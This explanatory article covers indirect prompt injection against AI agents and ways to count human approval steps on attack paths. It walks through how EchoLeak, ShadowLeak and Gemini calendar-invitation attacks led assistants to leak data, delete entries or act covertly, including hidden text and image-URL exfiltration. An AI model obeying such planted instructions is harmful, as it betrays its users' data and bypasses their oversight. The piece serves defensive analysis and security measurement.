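# Human checkpoints between attacker input and AI agent actions, and how to measure them

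## How does an attacker's text become an agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by sending email, running commands or making payments. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a single request to a piece of software, including its arguments, such as "send this text to this address". A surrounding program runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

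An agent that handles email reads every message that arrives, and anyone who knows the address can send one. These messages are untrusted input, meaning any content the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written. Web pages, shared documents and calendar invitations also count. The model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which sentences are instructions and which are only material to work on.

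In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in untrusted input so that the agent follows them. The user is the victim, whereas in direct prompt injection the user types the malicious instructions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts the indirect form with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by holding the input to a strict format, but an email in ordinary English has no such format.

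Many of the instructions an agent obeys would do no harm, such as an email's request for a summary in rhyme. The concern is consequential actions, which are tool calls that send data out, spend money, change permissions or destroy something. An attack path is a route by which untrusted input can lead to such an action in a given deployment. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists three ingredients of data-stealing attacks, which he had by then seen in a dozen products: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to get data out. An attack path that ends in a payment or a wiped calendar does not require access to private data.

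A human checkpoint is a point on an attack path where the process pauses until a person makes a decision. Designers usually call a system with such points "human-in-the-loop".

### One email, step by step

Suppose an attacker emails a finance manager whose agent can read her mailbox, search the company's files and send email.

1. **The email arrives.** It carries no malware, so the spam filter lets it through. The manager could delete or report it at this point, if she happens to open it and finds it odd. The part that matters may be invisible to her, though. Microsoft (2026) describes attackers writing instructions in characters that mail programs do not display but that a model still receives with the raw text.
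2. **The agent reads it.** Perhaps she has asked for a summary of the morning's mail, or perhaps the agent runs by itself whenever a message comes in. If she asked, she has acted, but her request was about the mailbox and gave her no occasion to judge this email.
3. **The model treats a sentence in the email as an instruction.** This happens inside the computation, where no person can step in.
4. **The model writes a tool call,** say to send a contract to an outside address. The surrounding program can run it at once, or it can show her the request and wait.
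5. **The tool runs.** She may later find the message in her sent folder. If the action had been a deleted calendar entry, she could still put it back. The contract is gone.

She could have noticed the email when it arrived, or the message in her sent mail afterward, but both the delivery and the sending went ahead without her input. Only an approval request before the tool ran would have paused the attack until she decided, so it would be the only human checkpoint on this path.

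### From one click to none

Ordinary phishing needs the victim to act. UNU's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists the usual actions: clicking a malicious link, downloading a file, or entering a password on a fake website. A victim who declines stops the attack, and much of what companies teach their staff about email relies on this.

Zenity Labs' *AI Agents & 0-Click Exploits* describes how attacks stopped depending on an action by the victim. The first workplace assistants mostly read documents and answered questions. An attacker could hijack one by email, but the assistant could do little on its own, so almost all attacks were one-click, meaning the assistant showed the user a link that the user had to follow. Agents, by contrast, have tools they can use to act. In Zenity's example, a user connects an agent to the web, internal data and an email account. The agent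 then reads a web page containing instructions to summarise the internal data and email the summary to the attacker, and it has all the access it needs to comply. The model has the same weakness in both periods, but the agent can now perform the last step, which the victim previously had to perform.

The best-documented case shows that Zenity's dividing line is a little too sharp. Microsoft 365 Copilot was an older kind of assistant. It answered employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding what it found to the model's text, and it could not send email. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, still found a way to make it leak data without a click, an attack they named EchoLeak.

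*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Labs' own account, describes an attack that began with one email, which could come from any sender. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which was enough to get it past the classifier Microsoft used to detect injections. The researchers also made it cover many everyday office topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it in answer to many different questions. When the recipient asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The model then followed the email's instruction to take the most sensitive item in its context and build it into a web address on the attacker's server.

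The researchers needed several attempts to get that address out of the company. The first version displayed it as a link, which the employee would have had to click. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, because a browser fetches images automatically and the request delivers the data. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, so the request had to pass through one of Microsoft's own services. One route, through the file-sharing service SharePoint, worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, through Teams, required no action from the employee. Web engineering removed the need for both the click and the acceptance, without the attacker having to be more persuasive.

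Ravia writes that anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history, documents and messages that Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers. The two made it public on 11 June. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity but reported no known exploitation against customers, so EchoLeak is known only as a demonstration on a live product.

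The attack worked only after someone asked Copilot a question, so it was not strictly zero-click, although it is commonly called that. A zero-click attack succeeds without any act by the victim after the attacker's content arrives. Ravia more carefully says that the attack did not rely on any *specific* behaviour. A flaw in the email assistant Superhuman also required a user to act. Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, recounts that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email made the assistant send out the content of dozens of others, including financial and medical ones. Superhuman has since issued a fix.

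In some cases, even a user who watched closely could not have seen the data leave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email used visually hidden text to tell the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and send it to a web address. The agent made the web request from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring may not have recorded it. The researchers who found the attack reported that it succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests.

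### Calendar invitations and the half click

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) examine how much the victim has to do. They attacked Google's Gemini assistants (on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant) using their own accounts. Mostly they sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, but for some attacks they used an email's subject line. The attacker needs to know the victim's email address and little else. The victim's settings determine whether the invitation is added to the calendar automatically, and the researchers expect most people to have kept the default settings.

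| What the user had to do | What followed | The authors' risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about upcoming events | The assistant read abuse aloud | High |
| Ask about events or email, then reply with a word such as "thanks" | The assistant promoted an investment, deleted a calendar entry, switched on a boiler or lights, opened a window, opened a web page that downloaded a file or gave away the user's location, started a Zoom video call, or sent out meeting titles or an email's subject | Medium to critical |
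| Ask, follow a link the assistant offers, and enter personal details | Phishing | Very high |

The paper counts fourteen scenarios, eleven of which the researchers carried out. They infer two others, phishing from the investment promotion and a self-spreading worm from the email theft. For the last, disinformation planted in the assistant's long-term memory, they rely on another researcher's demonstration.

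The middle row is unusual because a user who types "thanks" is not authorising a window to open. Google had built Gemini so that one component agent could not launch another directly, and the attackers got around this by delaying the instruction until the user's next message. The attack therefore required a second human act, but that act protected no one because the user didn't know it would trigger anything. The paper's term for this is "1/2-click". The victim must also ask about meetings or mail, which could arguably make the attack one-click, but people ask such things several times a day, so in practice the attacker only has to wait.

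Their risk scores treat human effort similarly. The likelihood of an attack is the average of six factors, including how much the user must do. Phishing, where the victim has to follow a link and type in details, drops only from "very likely" to "likely" on this scale. The authors based this on judgement and did not test how many users would follow the link. If most would refuse, the scale understates how much their refusal reduces the risk.

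Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded with better detection of injections, stricter handling of web addresses and more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions. These requests added a human checkpoint where there had been only a polite reply. The researchers also favour confirmations but are wary of relying too much on the user. They recommend a countdown with a cancel button as a last resort, and leave it out of their estimate of the remaining risk because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack.

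### Hidden instructions in real phishing

All of these were researchers' demonstrations. In 2026, email-security companies began to report hidden instructions in criminals' mail. These reports need to be sorted by the hidden text's purpose, because text hidden from people is not always meant to steer an agent.

The largest numbers reflect attempts to evade spam filters rather than injections. Microsoft searched email for invisible characters in order to find injections. On 9 February 2026, daily matches jumped from roughly 21,000 messages to more than 1.3 million. Analysts found no instructions to any AI in a sample of these messages. The senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise the words.

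Other hidden text does address an AI, the one that filters email. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, write that almost all the injection their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in real attacks was an attempt to make security tools return a verdict of harmless. A researcher interviewed in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* had observed a few dozen distinct cases of a similar trick in one week, and had not seen it work. If it does work, an ordinary phishing email reaches the inbox, and the recipient still has to fall for it.

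By October, attackers had begun to shift their aim. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which each email carried a conventional lure for the recipient and a hidden instruction for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary could still present it as legitimate or urgent. In a related example, hidden text in an invoice told the assistant to list a change to the supplier's payment details as a priority task. A person still makes the payment, but relies on a summary that the attacker has partly written. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

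Later that month, Sublime Security published a case of an attack aimed at an agent that can act. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails sent mostly to financial controllers, which claimed to be from their chief executive or a co-founder and included invoices of about $88,000. Invisible text contained instructions for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its attachment to what looked like the company's own accounts-payable address, where a colleague or an automated process might pay the invoice. When Sublime tested the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in their summary, and some recognised the injection and advised reporting it. Trent considers the technique still experimental but expects it to spread as companies let agents act on email.

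Barracuda's advice includes human approval for payments and for changes to suppliers' details. Trent also wants human controls on the release of payments, with a call back to verify, and Google had already added confirmations to Gemini. Each of these measures would put a person between the attacker's text and the consequential action. How much protection does that human step give?

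## How can the human steps on that path be counted?

Security teams have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws, to record whether an attack needs help from its victim. An assessor fills in fields on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and on the damage, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists User Interaction among the fields on ease of exploitation, along with others such as the privileges the attacker needs.

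CVSS has recorded the user's part in an attack in more detail over time, according to Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0*. In version 2, assessors included it in a general rating of the attack's complexity. Version 3 gave it a separate field with two values, None and Required. Version 4 split Required into Passive, for acts that a user could not reasonably recognise as part of an attack, and Active, for acts that an educated user could spot. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* gives a routine login as an example of Passive and switching off an operating system security feature as an example of Active.

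The definitions below follow CERT/CC's *User Interaction*, a reference page from the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

| Version | Value | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | An attacker can exploit the system without interaction from any user |
| 3 | Required | A user must take some action before an attacker can exploit the flaw |
| 4 | None | An attacker can exploit the system without interaction from any other human |
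| 4 | Passive | The targeted user has limited interaction with the system and the attacker's payload, of a kind that "would be considered involuntary", and need not actively subvert any protection |
| 4 | Active | The targeted user must "perform specific, conscious interactions" with the system and the payload, or must actively subvert a protection |

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 under version 3.1, with User Interaction set to None. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the full entry, which describes a low-complexity attack over the network by someone without privileges. The formula multiplies the exploitability term by 0.85 for None and by 0.62 for Required. If Microsoft had chosen Required and kept the other values, the score would have been 8.2, which is High instead of Critical. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* shows a second assessment that also sets User Interaction to None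 but scores 7.5 because it assumes less damage.

Microsoft's choice of None is debatable, though. Read literally, version 3's Required covers the question that an employee had to ask Copilot. None makes sense if the question counts as ordinary use of the product, which will happen sooner or later whatever the attacker does. Version 4's Passive seems to fit better, but it is awkward too, because the employee asks the question deliberately and only the contact with the attacker's email is involuntary. Version 4 also allows for participation by a "user-initiated process", so an assessor could argue that even a nightly agent run counts as user interaction if the user set it up months ago.

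The larger problem for counting human checkpoints is at the other end of the scale. A victim who follows a phishing link and a manager who reads and approves a payment request would both be rated Active, and requiring a second manager's approval would not change the rating. Microsoft's severity rules for AI flaws have the same limit. They rate a prompt injection that steals another user's data as Critical if it needs no user interaction and Important if it needs "one or more clicks". These scales were built to rate flaws, and for that purpose the step from zero to one matters most. They don't show an operator how many people must act before a wire transfer goes through.

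### Autonomy as one factor in ten

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has a newer score for agents, called AIVSS. Huang (2026) announced the current version on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts from a flaw's CVSS score (version 4 only) and raises it according to what the agent can do. The assessor rates each of ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1, including the agent's tools, memory and ability to change its own configuration.

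OWASP defines the autonomy factor by whether the agent can commit actions "without human co-sign". An agent with a human always in the loop gets 0. One that acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed settings gets 0.5, and one that acts alone in production or critical systems gets 1. Two formulas then combine the parts:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

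AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In OWASP's first worked example, an attacker injects instructions into an agent that has code-generation tools, and the agent infects internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factors add up to 9, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52, and the final score is 9.9. If the operator made a person co-sign every action, autonomy would drop from 1 to 0 and the uplift to about 0.47, but the score would still round to 9.9. Autonomy can never account for more than a tenth of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, and here that gap is only 0.6. The gap is larger in OWASP's example of an insider who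 poisons an agent's database, where the CVSS score is 5.8, but the same change would only lower the final score from 8.9 to 8.4.

Human approval could also enter through the mitigation factor, where it would affect the score much more. If the assessor accepted it as a strong defence, the first example would fall from 9.9 to 6.6. OWASP sensibly reserves the "strong" rating for validated defences that hold under real operating conditions. But the whole reduction then depends on one judgement about whether the approval works, and the formula can't account for a second approver.

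### HITL load: human steps as a cost

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), from a mostly Microsoft team, includes a count of human interventions. The team wanted to show a benefit of information-flow control, a strict kind of defence that usually looks bad in tests because agents that use it finish fewer tasks.

The defence works by attaching labels to data. One label records integrity: a piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. Another records who may read the data. If Anna, Ben and Carol may read one file, and Ben, Carol and David may read another, then only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. The labels carry over to every tool call the model writes, and ordinary software checks each call against a policy before running it. There are two main policies:

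- **Trusted action.** The call may run only if the agent decided on it, and filled in the arguments that matter, before any untrusted text entered the model's context.
- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data may run if every recipient has the right to read that data.

Consequential actions must generally satisfy the trusted-action policy, but a call that sends data out may satisfy either policy. If a call fails this check, the software blocks it or refers it to a person. Persuasive wording in an injected instruction can't sway the decision, because no language model makes it. The guarantee depends on correct labels and well-chosen policies.

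Kolluri and colleagues measure how often a person has to step in. They give an agent a set of *n* tasks and record the tool calls it makes on each. Let *v* be the number of calls on a task that fail the policy check. Then:

HITL load = the sum of *v* over all tasks the agent completed

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with *v* ≤ k) ÷ n

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks. It completes the first with no failed checks and the second with two, and it never finishes the third. Its HITL load is 2, its TCR@0 is one third, and its TCR@2 is two thirds. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without human approval, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when a person is always available to approve. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared the TCR@0 of defended agents with the TCR@∞ of undefended ones, which made the defences seem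 to reduce task completion more than they do.

They tested four designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in banking, Slack, travel and general workspace settings. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential call. The second adds labels and needs approval only when a check fails. The third, FIDES, also keeps untrusted text in sealed variables, which the planning model can pass to tools without reading. Their own design, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. It gives the model the policies and labels in advance so the model can plan around them, and it can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. The table shows averages over five runs for the newest model they tested and an older one.

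| Design | GPT-5: HITL load | GPT-5: TCR@0 | GPT-5: TCR@∞ | GPT-4o: HITL load | GPT-4o: TCR@0 | GPT-4o: TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% | 59.4 | 28.0% | 72.2% |
| Basic with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% | 39.4 | 38.4% | 72.2% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% | 7.8 | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% | 23.8 | 42.5% | 61.4% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed more tasks than the basic agent and needed a seventh of the interventions. On the same benchmark it also had the lowest load with two other reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini. With GPT-4o the order changes, and FIDES has by far the lowest load. Part of the reason is in the formula. HITL load leaves out failed tasks, so a design that fails at exactly the tasks for which it would need a person looks more autonomous than it is. TCR@k doesn't have this defect, since a failed task counts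 against the agent at every k. (FIDES still beat Prudentia on TCR@0 with GPT-4o, so the defect isn't the whole story.)

The second benchmark, WASP, has an agent browse simulated GitLab and Reddit sites on which an attacker has planted instructions. The basic agent needed between 1.0 and 3.65 approvals per task on average, depending on the model and the site, and attacks diverted it in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack diverted it. These tasks suit its design unusually well because the user only wants to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent can do either without reading anything strangers wrote.

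### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues call it endorsement when Prudentia asks a user to vouch for data. Their example is a harmless email containing a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten tool calls one by one, so the HITL load is 10. If the user endorses the email first, the software relabels it as trusted and the agent works through all ten items without further approval, so the HITL load is 1.

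A user who endorses an email judges its text before knowing exactly what the agent will do with it, while a user who approves a tool call sees the recipient or the amount. If the tenth item on the list is malicious, one hasty endorsement of the email lets it through. With separate approvals, the user would see that item again as its own request, though it would be the tenth in a row.

Endorsement also depends on what the screen displays. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of an instruction in an HTML comment, which reaches the agent with the rest of the page but does not appear in the browser's normal view. Displaying the comment would help only partly, because an attacker can write the instruction in an encoding that the model can decode and the reader cannot. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these screens to future work. For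 confidential data, they decided against any equivalent of endorsement and prefer to have the user approve each call, because whether it is right to share something depends so much on the situation.

### What these counts assume

Fewer human steps give a better score on HITL load and TCR@k. Kolluri and colleagues count interventions when there is no attack. No real person took part, and they assume that the person approves every request the policy check refers. They report that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo, but this result depends partly on a further assumption that a person would review and stop any harmful call. They therefore did not measure how well the human step protects against attacks.

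Other published counts have the same focus. *READY or Not* (2026) measures the share of an agent's finished work that goes to a person and treats it as the burden of review. Unlike HITL load, its formula for overall reliability includes the probability that the reviewer resolves a case correctly. *ACEM* (2026) estimates the cost of software projects using a four-level scale of human involvement, from one review per feature up to approval of every action.

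It is reasonable to count approvals as a burden, since they take time and a company should know how many it asks its staff for. But the same approval may be the only thing that stops the finance manager's agent from sending out a contract, and her company can't learn that from a measure that counts approvals only as a burden.

### The path count

To count human steps as protection, an operator can start from the attack and work out how many times a person would have to decide in the attacker's favour before the harm occurs. This takes three stages.

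1. **List the attack paths.** Write down every kind of untrusted input the agent reads and every consequential action its tools allow, and trace each route from one to the other.
2. **Count the informed decisions on each path.** A decision counts if the path cannot continue without it and if, before the action takes effect, the person sees either the attacker's text or the action that came out of it.
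3. **Report the minimum for each level of harm.** If *d(p)* is the number of informed decisions on path *p*, the figure for a level of harm is the smallest *d(p)* among all open paths that lead to it. Where no path leads to it, the entry is "no path", which is a much better result than 0.

The first step is laborious but feasible. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes an automated audit of eleven agents that traced attacker-controlled text from its source to a dangerous operation, counting each route once. The text arrived in skills, which are packages of instructions that users add to an agent. The audit confirmed 104 vulnerable paths, of which 49 ended in running commands and 27 in disclosing files. The second step needs care because eight of the agents had approval features that covered 89 of the 104 paths, and 31 of those 89 remained exploitable. A product's settings page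 is therefore poor evidence that a path includes a human decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends following a proposed action from approval to its lasting effect and checking that a refusal blocks every route, a test that its author's own approval queue failed.

People make several kinds of decision about an agent, and the published lists only partly overlap. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common designs: approval before an action, review after it, and agents that run freely until a risk signal makes them stop and ask. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also lists decisions in which a person may set the goal, approve a plan or watch the work as it happens. Six kinds cover most of the decisions an operator will meet, once endorsement is added from Kolluri and colleagues and standing permissions are added from the settings of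 everyday products.

| Kind of decision | What the person decides | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the task | Whether the agent should do a job, such as summarising the mail | No. The person has not yet seen anything from the attacker |
| Endorsing data | Whether a text is safe to act on | Yes, if the screen displays everything the model will read |
| Approving a plan | Whether a list of intended steps is right | Yes, if the agent wrote the plan after reading the untrusted input and the plan shows the consequential action |
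| Approving an action | Whether one tool call, with its arguments, may run | Yes |
| Granting a standing permission | Whether a whole class of actions may run from now on | No. The person decided before the attack and sees nothing of it |
| Reviewing afterwards | Whether a finished action was right | No, unless the system holds back the effect until the review |

When a person approves a plan before the agent has read anything untrusted, the approval can't reveal an injection. It may still help a great deal if the software then holds the agent to the approved steps, because an injected instruction to email a stranger wouldn't match any of them. The path is then closed and comes off the list. If a user grants a standing permission by clicking "always allow" on an approval request, the count for that path drops from 1 to 0, perhaps for years, even though the product's design hasn't changed.

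A review that happens after the agent acts is not counted, because it comes too late to block the attacker. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes an agent that has already done something irreversible by the time it asks a human, and calls the exchange "notification rather than control". A later review has some value when the action can be undone, and an operator could report it alongside the count.

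### Four paths in one email agent

A company whose agent summarises mail, runs a nightly filing job, drafts replies and prepares payments might find these four paths from an incoming email to some harm. The company sets the levels of harm itself.

| Path | What people do | Informed decisions | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary, and the agent leaks confidential data in the address of an image that loads automatically | One person starts the task | 0 | Serious |
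| The nightly run reads the email and forwards files to an outside address | Nobody does anything | 0 | Serious |
| The agent drafts a misleading reply to a customer, and the user must press send | One person approves the action | 1 | Moderate |
| The agent prepares a payment to a false account, and two people must release it | Two people approve the action | 2 | Severe |

The company would report 2 for severe harm, 0 for serious harm and 1 for moderate harm. Over all four paths, the minimum is 0 and the mean is (0 + 0 + 1 + 2) ÷ 4, or 0.75.

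The user's action in the first row adds nothing to the count, though it might qualify as Passive under CVSS version 4. By the same rule, the "thanks" in the Gemini calendar attacks and the question that triggered EchoLeak both count as 0.

An attacker doesn't pick a path at random, so a mean of 0.75 can overstate how often a person stands between a stranger's email and the harm. Anyone who wants the company's files will take one of the first two paths, where payment approvals won't slow them down. If the company added a third approver for payments, the mean would rise to 1.0, but the files would be just as exposed.

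The mean has another weakness, which is that it depends on how finely someone slices the list. Suppose the nightly run can reach ten folders and the assessor enters each as its own path. There are now thirteen paths with three decisions among them, and the mean falls to 0.23, although nothing about the agent has changed. The minimum is 0 on either list. (OWASP also tells assessors not to average AIVSS scores across findings, for the separate reason that the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning.)

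The minimum has weaknesses. If the assessor overlooks a path, the true minimum may be lower than the reported one but can't be higher, so a reported minimum of 2 means "at most 2". The minimum also stays at 0 when a company fixes only one of two paths that are both at 0, so it would be fair to report how many paths share the minimum. A company can also make its figure for severe harm look better by rating a harm as less serious. This company's figure is 2, but it would be 0 if the company had rated the loss of its files as severe. To avoid this, the company should set the levels of harm before it counts the human steps.

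The count also doesn't measure how likely an attack is to be stopped. Two paths can both have a count of 0 even though a filter stops nearly all attempts on one and none on the other. Likewise, the reviewer on a path with a count of 1 could be a careful accountant or someone who approves everything. Only the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, would distinguish the two.

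### What is published and what is new

The nearest published relative is a measure called Privilege-Escalation Distance. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, draw a deployment as a graph in which the nodes are stages of the system and the arrows show which stage can influence which. The distance is the length of the shortest route from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

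PED = min dist(u, π), over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions π

They read a higher distance as more barriers. But each arrow normally adds 1 to the distance, whether or not anything on it could stop an attack. One could draw EchoLeak as an email, a retrieval step, the model, an image and an outgoing web request. That path has a distance of 4 but includes no human decisions. If the operator added another automatic step, such as translating incoming mail, the distance would grow to 5, but nobody would be safer.

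Dehghantanha and Homayoun allow other weights for the arrows but don't pursue the idea. If an arrow has weight 1 where a person must make an informed decision and 0 everywhere else, their distance becomes the minimum described here. Any standard shortest-path algorithm can compute it once someone has drawn the graph.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) takes a second related approach. It breaks attacks on a medical system into trees and scores each path with CVSS. Its prompt-injection branch scores 7.5. Human involvement affects such a score only through the User Interaction field, so the score shares that field's limits. The November 2026 taxonomy by Chang and colleagues, among the most recent, sorts prompt injections along nine dimensions. Two of them concern what a human reader could see or understand, but none records how many people have to decide.

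No published metric appears to count human decisions along attack paths and report the minimum. The attack graph, the shortest route, endorsement and most of the kinds of decision come from the literature. This reference adds the 0-or-1 weight for human decisions, the rules on which kinds count, the separate minimum for each level of harm and the four-path example. Nobody has tested whether deployments with a higher minimum have fewer successful attacks.

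### Would the count reward useless prompts?

One objection is that a company that wants a better number will add more approval requests, and people who face too many stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent. One interrupts its reviewer five times. The other asks about everything, and by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer approves by reflex and lets the malicious one through. The second guard has "more oversight and the worse outcome". This is a plausible model of fatigue, but it involved no human subjects. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) likewise finds that too many escalations make human review less effective. It adds that an attacker could flood the reviewer with requests on purpose, and it proposes a fixed budget of approvals.

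The objection would be decisive against a plain total of approvals, but a minimum over paths is harder to inflate. In the to-do list example, approving ten separate actions puts one human decision on each path, and so does endorsing the email once. The HITL load is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the path count is 1 in both. Confirming every harmless calendar entry wouldn't raise the path count either, because those confirmations aren't on any path to harm. To raise it, a company has to work on the path with the fewest human decisions.

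Other measures often work better than a prompt. The company in the example could stop its mail client from loading outside images, which closes the first path without adding an approval request. It could then require approval when the nightly run forwards files to an address outside the company, which gives the second path a count of 1. The minimum over the remaining paths is then 1, and staff see one new request, only when files are about to leave the company. With reader labels of the kind Kolluri and colleagues use, the software could skip that request when the recipient already has the right to read the files. On WASP, Prudentia blocked every attack with no human steps, while the basic agent had up to 3.65 approvals per task. A crude count of approvals would rank the basic agent higher. To avoid this, the path count must record "no path" rather than 0 for the planted instructions under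 Prudentia.

A vendor could still inflate the count by following every approval with "Are you sure?" and claiming two decisions, so repeated requests to the same person on the same information should count as one. A useful prompt on one path can also tire the person who guards another, and the minimum would not reflect this, so the count should be reported with a measure of burden such as HITL load. Two deployments can both have a minimum of 1 while one makes three requests a day and the other makes three hundred.

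No counting rule can answer one part of the objection, which is that a count of decisions measures only opportunities to refuse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that tests of oversight should measure detection, the quality of the intervention, the time it takes and how well people recover, "not merely the presence of an approval widget". Counting can establish from the design alone that a path has no informed decision on it, and so gives nobody a chance to refuse. Only experiments with people can determine whether someone who has that chance will use it.

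## How many human checkpoints do deployed agents keep?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 widely used agent systems as they stood in April 2026. They range from coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor to platforms on which companies build their own agents. The survey relies on public material: official documentation, engineering blogs, developers' safety reports and accounts of incidents. Two researchers independently coded a random fifth of the sample and settled on five kinds of security mechanism that involve a person. One coded the rest, and the other spot-checked the results. A system counts as having a kind of mechanism if it ships at least one mechanism of that kind.

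| Mechanism | What the person does | Systems, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Sets which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 16 |
| Runtime approval | Allows or refuses an action while the agent waits | 15 |
| Written policy | Writes rules for the agent to follow | 14 |
| Trust labels | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Only gives the task, and the system checks each action against it | 0 |

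Among the mechanisms in use, only runtime approval can put an informed human decision on an attack path. People set scope limits and write policies before any attack, so neither adds to the path count. A scope limit may do better by closing the path, since an agent without network access can't send a contract anywhere. Written policies are often weaker. In five of the fourteen cases, the policy is plain language that the model itself has to follow, and an injected instruction can contradict it.

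At most 15 of these 21 systems therefore had a human checkpoint on some path. Wang and colleagues recorded whether the feature existed, but its form varies widely. Claude Code, in its default mode at the time, asked before every shell command. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked only when a command would reach outside its sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine. Devin asked its user to approve a plan and later the finished code. Manus and ChatGPT's custom actions asked the user to allow an action without giving any context, so the user's answer wouldn't count as an informed decision.

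### How checkpoints disappear in use

The most common approval dialog in the survey lets the user apply an answer for the rest of the session or permanently. Each approval saved this way expands what the agent may do without asking, which Wang and colleagues call scope creep. They counted only two systems that supported narrowing those permissions again, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw.

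Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives rare figures on how far this goes. Claude Code runs commands on a developer's own machine, so a hijacked session can do nearly anything the developer can. As of June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.
- 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed a whole interpreter, such as Python.
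- 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

An interpreter rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python script, and a script can delete files, read passwords and send both across the internet. Anthropic treats such rules as practically equivalent to allowing everything. It doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. About 48% of users had let arbitrary code run without being asked if the figures cover all active users, and about 24% if they cover only those who wrote rules. The share of users with rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

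The 62% includes both people who once clicked a box and people who switched off every prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many bypass sessions ran on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing, where skipping the prompts may be sensible. It also published the figures to justify replacing the prompts, and its users are mostly programmers, who are probably quicker to write such rules than people using an email assistant. Still, the figures record people's actual settings, and they make it hard to believe that a product's default settings describe how people use it.

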